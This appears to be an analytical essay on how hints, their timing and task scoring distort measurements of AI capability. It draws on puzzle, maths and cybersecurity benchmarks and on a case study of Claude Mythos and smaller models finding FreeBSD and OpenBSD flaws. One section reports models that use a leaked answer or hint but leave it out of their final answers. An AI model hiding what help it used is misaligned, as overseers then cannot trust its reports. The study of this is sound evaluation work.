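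A badly written web application may have several ways to break in, and here the description steered the agent away from a better one. A tester who treated AutoGPT's score with the description as the limit of what it could do without help would make the agent look safer than it is.

The scoring in other benchmarks hides many of these alternative routes. CyberGym counts an input as a failure if it also crashes the repaired program, because it has triggered something other than the intended flaw. Agents produced 759 such inputs. Thirty-five of them still crashed the newest version of the program, and from these Wang and colleagues identified nine previously unreported flaws. On AgentCyberRange's web track, agents get credit only for flaws on the benchmark's own list. GPT-5.5 found one that was not on the list, a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and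 other media with AI.

A benchmark needs strict scoring to tell whether the agent solved the task it was given, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. The unaided scores measure how often an agent found the intended flaws. Its chance of doing some damage is higher, so the scores overstate how much an attacker needs the hint.

### Taking hints away

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles instead of flaws, and took information away instead of adding it. The puzzles come from a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems they already know the answers to. About a fifth of the posts include hints from the person who set the puzzle. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles as posted, then again with the hints removed.

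Forty of the 255 puzzles had hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1's success rate on these puzzles from 55.3% to 44.7%, and Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints, where the success rates fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points. On the about 21 puzzles with a single hint, removing it changed the success rate by at most 4.8 points, which is one puzzle.

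The other puzzles had no hints to remove, so the models saw exactly the same text both times and any change between the two runs was noise. Their success rate changed by at most 1.4 points, although between 9 and 13 puzzles went from solved to unsolved and a similar number went the other way. At that rate, about two puzzles in a group of 40 would flip each way, and so few flips are less likely to cancel out. A net change of two puzzles, or five points, would therefore be unremarkable. GPT-6.1's loss of four puzzles is about twice that, and Opus 5.5's loss of six is harder to put down to luck. The change on single-hint puzzles is well within the noise.

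This result does not show that single hints are useless. Puzzle setters probably add hints when nobody is solving a puzzle, so the puzzles with several hints are likely to be harder, and the later hints are likely to give more away. The puzzles with hints were harder than the rest. With the hints removed, GPT-6.1 solved 45% of them, compared with 80% of the puzzles that never had any. The result does suggest that the first hint a person thinks of giving is often too general to supply the crux step, or contains something a strong model would have worked out anyway.

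### What an average cannot tell

All these experiments compare average success rates over many tasks, and the difference between two averages doesn't give the gap on any one task. Suppose a model's average success rate on 100 tasks is 16% alone and 32% with a hint, roughly like GPT-5.5 on the web track. At least three very different sets of tasks, all hypothetical, would produce these averages.

| | Tasks all alike | Hint saves a few attempts | Hint is indispensable |
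|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Every task: 16% alone, 32% with the hint | 8 tasks: always solved. 24 tasks: 1 in 3 alone, always with the hint. 68 tasks: never solved | 16 tasks: always solved. 16 tasks: one in a million alone, always with the hint. 68 tasks: never solved |
| Average alone | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Average with the hint | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten unaided attempts | about 83 | about 32 | about 16 |

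In the middle column, "it only needed one hint" fairly describes the 24 tasks that the hint made easy, because the model would soon have solved them without it. In the last column, the same description is badly misleading. The averages don't distinguish the two cases, and a real benchmark probably contains tasks of both kinds.

Repeated runs give a better picture of how the flaws differ. The figures for GPT-5.5's three unaided runs on the web track imply that it found 5 of the 110 flaws every time, 12 twice, 14 once and 79 never. If it had the same 16% chance of finding each flaw, it would have found about 7 twice and 37 once, and hardly any three times. So the flaws clearly differ a lot in how likely GPT-5.5 is to find them. It finds a few reliably and may never find many of the others.

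When GPT-5.5 was told which pages were faulty, it found 52 flaws at least once in three runs, compared with 31 without that information. So it found at least 21 flaws with the hint that it missed in all three unaided runs. Three failures are compatible with an unaided success rate as high as 63% or as low as one in a billion, so they don't show whether the model was close to finding these flaws without the hint.

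More unaided runs on those flaws would narrow this down. Each run takes GPT-5.5 about 28 minutes and covers all the flaws in one application, so a hundred runs on each of the 15 applications would take about 700 hours of computer time, which testers could spread over many machines. If GPT-5.5 missed a flaw in all hundred runs, its unaided success rate on that flaw would be below about 3%. If it found the flaw five or ten times, any determined user could close the gap by rerunning the model.

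## What a hint says and when it comes

A hundred reruns would show how often GPT-5.5 finds a flaw without help. To judge what a particular hint added, a tester also has to know what information the hint gave and how far the solver had got before receiving it.

### What a hint can convey

In 1769 Leonhard Euler guessed that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Suppose a student who can write simple programs, but doesn't know whether Euler was right, has to prove or disprove his guess. A teacher could help in several ways.

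| What the hint conveys | What the teacher might say | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That a solution exists | "Somebody has settled this." | Everything, though without wondering whether it is worth the time |
| Which method to use | "Write a program." | Realise that the program should look for an exception |
| The key idea | "Euler was wrong." | Search for the exception without knowing how far to go |
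| Which paths are dead ends | "Don't bother trying to prove it." | The same, because ruling out a proof leaves only an exception |
| Where to look | "You won't need a number above 144." | Run a search that takes a laptop seconds |

Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found the exception by computer in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. There are only about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, so the last hint leaves almost no work. The hint also implies that an exception exists, though the teacher never said so.

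Suppose the teacher tries to give nothing away and says only, "Don't worry, this one doesn't need a clever idea." A proof would have to cover infinitely many numbers, which would surely need a clever idea, so the only solution without one is to find an exception by brute force. With a minute's thought, a student can work out from the remark that Euler was wrong and that a computer can reach the exception. The teacher meant to reassure the student but gave away the crux step. A student who takes the remark only as encouragement gains nothing from it. For one who works out what it implies, and who would otherwise have tried a search in one attempt out of twenty, it is worth about 4.3 bits.

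The timing of encouragement can also reveal information. A tutor who says "keep going" whatever the student does tells the student nothing about which approach is right. If the tutor says it only when the student is on the right track, and the student had eight equally plausible approaches, the first "keep going" conveys three bits of information.

How much a hint gives away also changes as the solver improves, which matters when hints are used in training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve a training method that learns from a problem only if some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts, the chance of such a mixture is under 1% if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries and over 99% if it succeeds half the time. The ideal hint therefore raises the success rate to about a half, and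 a hint that does this early in training may be too strong later. Liao and colleagues got their best results by having the model keep rewriting its own hints from a reference solution as it learned.

### Feeding a model more and more of a solution

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a solution a model needs before it can finish the rest. They used two versions of a small Qwen model, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that answers more directly. They split the first model's reasoning into "episodes", starting a new one at words such as "wait" or "hmm". Then they gave the direct model each problem with no episodes, with the first one, the first two, and so on, and looked for the shortest opening that led to a correct answer.

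On three sets of competition problems, the direct model solved 36% to 50% without a hint. A short opening of the reasoning let it solve another 23% to 33%, and the full reasoning let it solve 33% to 60%. One passage of the paper seems to give the hint percentages as shares of all problems, but a caption gives them as shares of the problems the model couldn't solve alone. When a partial hint worked, the model needed on average 27.5% of the reasoning's episodes and 11.9% of its text.

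Only 25% to 32% of problems stayed solved as the researchers added reasoning episodes. On the rest, the model succeeded with one opening and failed with a longer one. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal episodes matter much more than the amount of reasoning, and that extra episodes can distract the model.

Chance could produce much of this pattern, though, because the published procedure runs the direct model once at each length. If the extra text did no harm and the model had an 80% chance of success at every length from some point on, it would still get through ten lengths in a row without a failure only 11% of the time.

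The same problem affects the count of problems that hints unlocked. The procedure stops at the first success, so a problem with a long solution gets many tries. A model that ignored the hints and had a 10% chance of success on each try would still succeed at least once in 25 tries 93% of the time. A fair comparison would give the model 25 attempts at the problem without hints, to show how many of these successes were due to the hints.

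The decisive pieces tended to come early. Of the problems that needed a hint, 90% were solved within the first 25 episodes. Fan and colleagues also applied the procedure to about a thousand varied problems, mostly mathematical, to build a training set. The direct model solved 357 alone and 264 with part of the reasoning, with a median hint of 215 tokens, or roughly 160 words, for those 264. The other 382 needed all of the reasoning or stayed unsolved, with a median of 14,894 tokens. But the researchers counted only 421 of the roughly one thousand solutions as correct, so some of the 382 may have failed only because the hint came from a failed attempt.

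An early hint may help so much because a solver usually chooses its approach at the start. In *Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention* (2025), a stronger model interrupts a weaker one and inserts 1 to 32 tokens. Accuracy rose most as the insertion grew from one token to four, and more slowly after that. Four tokens are about three words, which is too few to explain much but enough to start a sentence in another direction. However, the stronger model also chose where to interrupt, and knowing which word is wrong is already a revealing hint.

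### Useful and useless hints look alike

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested something close to whether a strong hint can be recognised by reading it, using eight small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in arithmetic, logic and common sense. When it got one wrong, the researchers showed it its own reasoning and the correct answer and asked it to write a hint that did not contain the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint.

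Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt itself, because the researchers compared it only with the first attempt, not with a second attempt made without a hint. Many of the hints were too general, contradicted themselves or had no real content, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

Hints that led to a correct answer had nearly the same keywords as hints that did not. "Total cost" and "calculate total" were among the most common in both groups, as were "basketball player" and "hockey player". The comparison is crude, since most of these words come from the questions. A list of keywords would hardly distinguish a hint to add the delivery charge before the discount from a hint to add it after, so there is good reason not to judge hints by their general tone or vocabulary.

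Harmful hints can be just as hard to spot. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 40 cases in which a hint made a model change a correct answer about an image to a wrong one. Most often, the hint pointed the model to a prominent object that had nothing to do with the question. In the next most common pattern, the hint was sound but the model still switched to a wrong answer.

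### Hints that leave no trace in the transcript

A reader of the transcript may also miss the hint's effect. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four collections, with and without the final answer added after the question. Some prompts attributed the answer to a professor, and others made it look like confidential data that someone had forgotten to delete. A third model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

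On AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 18% without a hint to an average of 42% with correct hints. The apparent leak worked best, at 71%. About 68 of the 96 usable responses in that condition were correct, compared with about 17 expected without the hint. About 50 correct answers therefore seem to depend on the leak, but only three of the 96 responses mention it, and the rest look like independent solutions.

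Models mentioned some kinds of hint more than others. Gemini scored 94% on the AIME problems when the professor's hint gave the bare answer, and it never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a sum it had to work out, it scored 75% and mentioned the hint 78% of the time. On a set of logic problems, both models mentioned leaks in 1% to 3% of responses and the professor in 17% to 47%.

An answer is an unusual hint because a model can copy it without understanding anything. A key idea has to appear in the solution in some form, so it can't disappear from the transcript the way an answer given as a hint can, but the transcript may not show where the idea came from. A proof that begins "consider the reflection of this point" reads the same whether the solver thought of the reflection or a coach suggested it.

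Access to a model's private reasoning makes it easier to tell what help the model had. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. Two other models each acknowledged them in 97.8% of reasoning traces, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of final answers. The final answer alone therefore can't be relied on to reveal what help the model had. Similarly, Maier's participants could not say where the idea of the pendulum came from.

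### Locating the crux step by rerunning

Researchers can find crux steps by experiment if they can restart the solver from any point in a solution. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence and recorded the final answers. Then they compared the runs that kept the sentence with runs in which the model replaced it with something different in meaning.

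The sentences with the greatest effect on the answer mostly set out a plan or abandoned an earlier idea. Sentences that carried out calculations had less effect, usually because an earlier plan had already made them likely.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The model's chance of ending up with the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts on a plan to convert the number to decimal and work from there. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses this jump because the model has not yet done the calculation at that point.

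Reruns like these can measure how often a model finds the crux itself, which a hinted run does not show. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 reruns from just before a key sentence, in 90 of 100 from just after it, and in 5 of 100 when it writes something else there. If r is the chance that the model writes the key sentence at that point, then 20% = r × 90% + (1 − r) × 5%, so r is about 18%. This rate applies to a solver that has already reached that point.

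When the crux step is rare, the method can find it without measuring r precisely. If 0 of 100 reruns succeed from before the sentence and 90 of 100 succeed from after it, the tester has found the crux step but knows only that r is below about 3%. The method also needs a correct solution to restart from. If the model has never produced one, the tester must borrow one from a person or a stronger model, and Li and Goyal found that models often handle borrowed reasoning badly.

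*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers delete an idea from a reasoning model's solution, the model often writes it again a little later. The paper measures how many times researchers must intervene to keep the idea out, and how much the answer changes when the idea is missing from the whole solution. A reader of a finished solution can guess how much the answer depends on an idea, but not how readily the model would return to it. If the model would have returned to the idea within a few sentences, a hint that supplies it saves little work.

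### The decisive error in a failed run

People who say "it only needed one hint" have often read a failed attempt and picked out the step where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this step the *decisive error* and defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts labelled this error in 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The labelling took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

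Automatic methods did much worse. The best one identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%, and 8.77% on runs from the one hand-built system in the collection. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves on the previous best by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-built system and 4.40 for the others, but accuracy is still low.

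Early errors can be harder to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that, for a system called Magentic-One, accuracy at finding the decisive step was 8% in the third of cases where that step came earliest, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the third where it came latest. An early wrong choice of approach may look sensible, while a program that crashes near the end is easy to notice. If the decisive pieces of a solution also tend to come early, as they did in Fan and colleagues' experiment, reviewers are most likely to miss the most important errors.

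Even a correct label does not show that the solver was close. Under the definition, the steps after the correction are adjusted so that they are correct too. A real solver may fix step 12 and then fail at step 15, and only reruns from the corrected step would show how often that happens. Some failures have no single decisive error, and most failures on task B from the first section would be like this. For such failures, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

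### Information that arrives late

The evidence is mixed on whether people use a hint better once they are stuck. For AI models, the evidence is clearer and mostly favours giving the information at the start.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) presented each of 600 tasks, such as writing a program or solving a word problem, in different ways. Sometimes the model got the full instructions in one message, and sometimes a simulated user revealed them piece by piece. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and mention only in a later message that two of his snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

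Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%. Averaged over models and tasks, the relative loss was 39%. In a smaller test with two models, performance also fell when the information came in just two messages. Rewording was not the main cause, since models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

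Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to separate a model's good runs from its typical ones. The score in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then build on their own wrong answers.

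One variation resembles a late revealing hint. After giving the information piece by piece, the user repeated every piece in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 50% to 67%. When the models got the same list at the start, they scored 91% and 84%. The final message contained everything they needed, but their earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

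These experiments withhold parts of the question, which no solver could have worked out alone, so they do not strictly test hints. They do show how much timing matters when the information stays the same.

Newer models have the same weakness. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found losses of 14 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations about questions that require several facts. Ten models lost 17% of their score on average when the question came in pieces, and 11.7% when they could also look up documents using the whole conversation so far.

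The loss seems to come mostly from how models handle a conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a breakdown between user and model, not a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this. Before training, its models lost at least 31% on mathematics problems that arrived in pieces, and training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss.

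Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies hold it back. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. In a second test, they replaced one reply at a time in 157 failed conversations, and in 48% of these at least one replacement led to success. Some of these reversals are probably luck, because there were about six replies to try per conversation, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest effects, only 43 came out the same way every time. Most of the conversations that improved did so with more than one of the replacements, so there was often no single turn where things had gone wrong.

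A model may also not use a hint that arrives while it is still reasoning. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a model given a hint in the middle of its reasoning either stopped thinking at once or began the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But" and went back to its own line of thought. The researchers rewrote the hints in the model's own style and ended them with questions. They also blocked the model from ending its reasoning or using those words for the next 200 tokens.

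Some models that get stuck do recover when someone leads them through the problem. In one example from *HintMR* (2026), a small model kept writing "getting stuck here" and then reached the correct answer with a series of seven hints. A solver that needs seven hints probably faces several hard steps, though, rather than one.

### How timing distorts the apparent gap

Suppose a solver finishes a problem 90% of the time if it gets the key idea at the start and 40% of the time if it gets the idea after a long wrong path. Alone, it finds the idea in one attempt out of 20, always after a long wrong path, so its unaided success rate is 1/20 × 40%, or 2%. A tester who gave the hint at the start and knew how often the solver finds the idea alone would calculate 1/20 × 90%, or 4.5%. That tester would expect a success about every 22 attempts, when the solver needs about 50. The early hint makes the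 solver look closer to solving the problem alone than it is, because the hint both supplies the idea and spares the solver the wrong path.

A late hint can mislead in the other direction. A tester who waits until the solver is lost, gives it the idea and sees it fail may conclude that the rest of the task is too hard, even though the same solver would have finished nine times out of ten if given the idea in a fresh session. This error is serious in an inability argument, because twenty failures after a long wrong path put an upper limit on the success rate only for runs in which the idea comes that late. An attacker can put the idea in the first message of a new session, or rerun the model until the idea happens to come early. Testers who want an upper limit should therefore give the hint at the start, where it has the best chance of working.

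Late hints can also make a solver look closer to a solution than it was, because the person giving the hint has usually read the attempt and chosen the hint to fit the mistake. The olympiad tutor did this when telling GPT-4 to drop dynamic programming. Such a hint both diagnoses the mistake and gives the solver another try. A tester can separate these effects by restarting the stuck solver on the same problem with an empty history and no hint. If it succeeds about as often as it did after the hint, it needed the fresh start.

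## Case study: software flaws found by Claude Mythos and by small models shown the code

In April 2026, several security companies argued publicly about how much of the work of finding a software flaw is knowing where to look. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found old flaws in large, heavily reviewed programs. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers because attackers could misuse it. That restriction would make little sense if cheap public models could do the same.

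### What Mythos had to go on

Two of the flaws became test cases. One had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. Its file-sharing code copied data from an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that the data would fit. The other had been in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, for 27 years. Part of that flaw was a missing check, which was dangerous only when a number was so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, like an odometer passing its highest reading. Two conditions that should exclude each other were then both true.

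The testers gave Mythos no hint about either flaw. They put each program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked Mythos to find a security flaw, and let it read and run the code. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with those Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. The testers used a tool that detects memory errors as a checker, and another copy of Mythos reviewed the reports. Assigning a file is a kind of hint, but a program can go through the list of files without knowing where any flaw is.

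On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Knowing in advance which run would find it would have cut the cost by a factor of about 400. On FreeBSD, Mythos scanned hundreds of files over several hours before it reported the flaw there.

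### Eight out of eight

AISLE published its reply the same day. The company sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws using other companies' models, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the flawed FreeBSD function (a self-contained piece of a program, here about 60 lines long) and told them that the data came from the network. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight detected the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

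The models' grades on the OpenBSD flaw ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of causes and proposed essentially the right repair, Kimi K2 got an A−, and Qwen3 32B called the code secure. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE told the models to consider how the code's comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around. This was a large hint, because the wraparound is the least obvious part of the flaw. The poor grades are at least as informative as the good ones, because these models failed even with the right function and the right idea in the prompt. But each model had only one try, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

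The main objection soon appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, where a commenter called johnfn compared Mythos to a prospector who searches a whole continent for gold, and AISLE to someone who points at one acre and asks whether it has any. Another commenter, tptacek, brought up Heartbleed, a famous 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. Any C programmer shown the faulty lines would spot the mistake at once, but somebody first had to pick those lines out of a large program. Someone replying to johnfn pointed out that AISLE had shown the models only about 27 lines of the FreeBSD function and had supplied a size limit that FreeBSD defines elsewhere.

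AISLE had conceded much of this in its own caveats. It wrote that a real search starts from a full codebase with no hints, and that its results were an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve in such a search. People who cited the results often left that out. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but he did not mention in that passage that AISLE had chosen the code. Schneier is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

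### The repaired code

Two days later AISLE added a second test, after a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the eight models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. AISLE ran the original and the repaired code through its models, usually three times each. Every run on the original code found the flaw. The table shows the results for the repaired code next to the OpenBSD grades.

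| Model | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 2 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | B− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |

The six models that were run three times each on the repaired code raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. AISLE's summary table marks Qwen3 as "Safe" on that code, although one of its three runs was wrong. Three of the models flagged the code every time, whether or not it had the flaw, so their eight-out-of-eight success is not evidence that they can recognize the flaw.

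AISLE took the result as support for its own view, since the surrounding system has to catch these errors. That is reasonable, but the result also means that the first test had not shown that most of these models could recognise the flaw. The exception is GPT-OSS-120b, which gave the right answer in all six runs.

### Semgrep's whole-file test

On 17 April, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test closer to what Mythos had done. Semgrep ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus eight times each, first on the whole file containing the flaw and then on the function alone. The prompt simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each row of the table combines the five models' results, for a total of 40 runs. The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results because some of its totals do not add up to eight runs per model.

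| Code shown | Full account of the flaw | Partial account | Right function, but as a secondary finding or with no cause given | Missed or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 1 | 10 | 29 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 4 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 0 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Given the whole file, three of 80 runs gave even a partial account of the flaw as their main finding. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting a different problem. Cutting the input to one function raised the number of full or partial accounts from 3 to 57. Finding the right function within a known file was therefore a large part of the difficulty, and Mythos had to find the file as well.

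Semgrep writes that GPT-5.4 got the correct function in eight of eight OpenBSD runs, but a model that sees only one function can hardly name another, so the more useful measure is whether it explains the flaw. Semgrep split the OpenBSD flaw into three components, and the one missing from most runs appears to be the wraparound. Only four of the 40 runs included it, and one of those still concluded that the code was safe. AISLE had put the wraparound in its prompt. The crux on OpenBSD therefore had at least two parts, the flaw's location and the wraparound, and AISLE had supplied both.

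Semgrep's prose doesn't always match its tables. It says DeepSeek did worst on the single FreeBSD function, with five misses and three empty replies, but those are DeepSeek's figures for the whole file. Given only the function, DeepSeek named it as faulty in four of eight runs. Semgrep also says all three American models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw, but in its tables Gemini gave no cause in any run.

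The FreeBSD results are also odd. No run earned the top grade, which required stating the size limit or the size of the overflow, and FreeBSD defines that limit in another file. Most of the partial accounts describe using rounding to bypass a length check, but the original function had no length check. Semgrep may have tested a copy that already contained the repair. If so, the FreeBSD half of its test would be weak evidence of whether models can find the original flaw. The OpenBSD half doesn't have this problem.

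Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, concluded that ordinary software should first pick out suspicious places for a model to examine. It admits that this result was "not unwelcome".

### Looping over every function

AISLE answered the objection about location by pointing out that a program can cut a codebase into functions and send each one to a cheap model, so nobody needs to know in advance which function is faulty. Several Hacker News commenters made the same point, and one wrote out the loop. This is the guessing argument from the second section. Picking one function out of 10,000 is a hint of about 13 bits, but at 5,000 tokens per request and $0.11 per million tokens, trying all 10,000 costs about $5.50.

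Checking false alarms can take much more work. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 functions have a serious flaw and the model flags all ten. The table shows how many alarms a person would have to check, at half an hour each, for different false alarm rates on the other 9,990 functions.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
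| 67%, as on the repaired code | 6,660 | 10 | 0.15% | about 3,300 |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 10 | 1% | about 500 |
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% | 55 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 10 | 91% | 5.5 |

At 67%, the loop has hardly narrowed the search, and a reviewer might as well read all the code. At 1%, one person can finish in a week and a half and will find ten serious flaws, which most companies would consider well worth the time. The argument over AISLE's first experiment therefore depends on this percentage, which the experiment did not measure.

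Models may wrongly flag ordinary code at a different rate than repaired code. The repaired function still copies data from the network into a small space, and AISLE's prompt drew attention to this, so the function looks about as suspicious as sound code can. Most functions don't copy data this way, and models probably flag them much less often. But Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, reported that models asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not", and that the problem was worse in languages like C that leave memory handling to the programmer. It found Mythos Preview clearly better in this respect.

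The loop can also supply the second part of the OpenBSD hint by asking about each of, say, 20 common kinds of mistake. That raises the cost to about $110, which is still trivial. But if each question has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of sound functions would set off at least one. Repeating each question and keeping only unanimous alarms doesn't help much, because three models made the same mistake about the repaired code in every run. The most common error was assuming that a length could be negative.

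With an automatic checker, false alarms waste only computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that their memory-error tool had produced no false positives, and that all 112 Firefox bugs found earlier with Opus 4.6 were real. But the tool needs an input that triggers the error. The CyberGym results showed that weaker models often fail to construct one, and AISLE's first test didn't require it. The loop also misses flaws that only appear when several functions interact.

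### AISLE's scanner

A week after its first post, AISLE built the loop as a scanner, which its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends each file of a codebase to a cheap model. The first request produces notes on what the file does, the second looks for flaws, and further requests challenge each finding over several rounds. Fort ran it over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, mostly with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model OpenAI then offered. The FreeBSD run, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other tests cost under $100 in total.

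Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real errors, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that part of the system confirmed at least one. Another, about 26 years old, went to the FreeBSD security team, which had not yet judged how serious it was. This is good evidence that a cheap model in a loop can find real errors nobody had pointed out, with little enough checking for one person to manage.

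It is weaker evidence about the flaw that Mythos found. Fort ran six models three times each on just the file that contained the flaw, before and after the repair. They found it in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file, down from 12 of 18 in the earlier test, so the extra rounds of checking clearly helped. But these runs began with the right file, and Fort counted only reports of this flaw, not false alarms about other code in the file. Fort does not show that the flaw would have been among the 30 to 40 findings that somebody read.

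The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full product had found in 2025, and some were not detected by any of the models. Fort does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. The instructions for the scanner, which AISLE calls *Nano-analyzer*, warn users that it examines each file separately, misses whole classes of flaw and will raise false alarms.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* measured how bad the false alarms can be. Its author, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, ran the scanner on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contains the flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scan produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived the scanner's checks. Only one of the 30 was a real defect, and it was a different one. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings survived, again without the flaw. The 29 false findings came from about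 20,000 lines of code. At the same rate per line, the 7.5 million lines of the whole kernel would produce about 11,000, whereas Fort reported hundreds. The rate evidently depends heavily on the model and on the code, and this subsystem handles network data, which makes it unusually suspicious.

The two misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar reran the scan on the faulty file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the checks in 11 of 14. In the first run, Gemma had hallucinated a length check. Adding a stage that prompted the same model to judge whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. The stage kept a correct report of the flaw in all five trials. So AISLE was right that a better system can make up for much of a small model's weakness, at least on the easier of the two flaws.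 But someone would have had to run the scan more than once without knowing that the file contained a flaw.

### Vidoc's replication

Vidoc Security, which also sells a flaw-finding product, used stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (14 April 2026). The testers gave each model the file that contained a flaw and had it divide the file into pieces. A separate agent then examined each piece and could consult the rest of the code.

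| Program | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption software) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption software) | partial | partial |

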